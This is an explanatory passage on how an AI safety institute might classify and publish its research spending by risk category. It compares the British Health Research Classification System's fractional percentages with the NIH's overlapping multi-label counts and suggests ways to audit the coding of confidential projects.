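Many British funders use the Health Research Classification System. It codes each grant by area of health, such as stroke or infection, and by type of research, such as finding causes or testing treatments. When a grant covers several areas, coders assign a percentage to each, so the totals add up to what the funder spent. Research relevant to health in general has its own category, so coders don't have to divide work on a general statistical method among specific diseases. An AI institute's cross-cutting work could also have its own category.

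The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, relies more on software. Its system searches grant descriptions for terms that experts have chosen and weighted for each category, then lists the projects that match. A project can belong to several categories, and its full cost generally counts towards each one. This is a good way to find all the research that touches on a disease, but the category totals overlap, so adding them up doesn't give the agency's budget.

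One systemic safety grant, for example, funds a University of Leeds team studying cooperation among AI agents in telecommunications, which could concern both autonomy and societal impact. If the grant were worth £200,000, the British method might put £100,000 under each risk, while the American one would put the full £200,000 under each. The first method corresponds to fractional counting of publications and the second to multi-label counting.

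The British institute would have to publish the amount, dates and a short description of each grant to allow this comparison. It already publishes titles and project leaders for the systemic programme, so mainly the amounts are missing.

The institute's own research would be harder to divide among risks, because staff don't apply for grants to do it. The institute would need to record how many months people spent on each project and what it paid for computing, laboratories and contractors. Coders inside the institute could then assign a percentage of each project to each risk and release only the totals. Where one large contract made up most of a category, the institute could combine several years' figures to avoid revealing the contract.

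Readers would still have to trust the coding of projects they couldn't see. For example, a coder would have to decide whether four people asking a chatbot about anthrax were working on biology or on safeguards. An auditor with security clearance could recode a sample of the secret projects and publish how often the new codes matched the originals.
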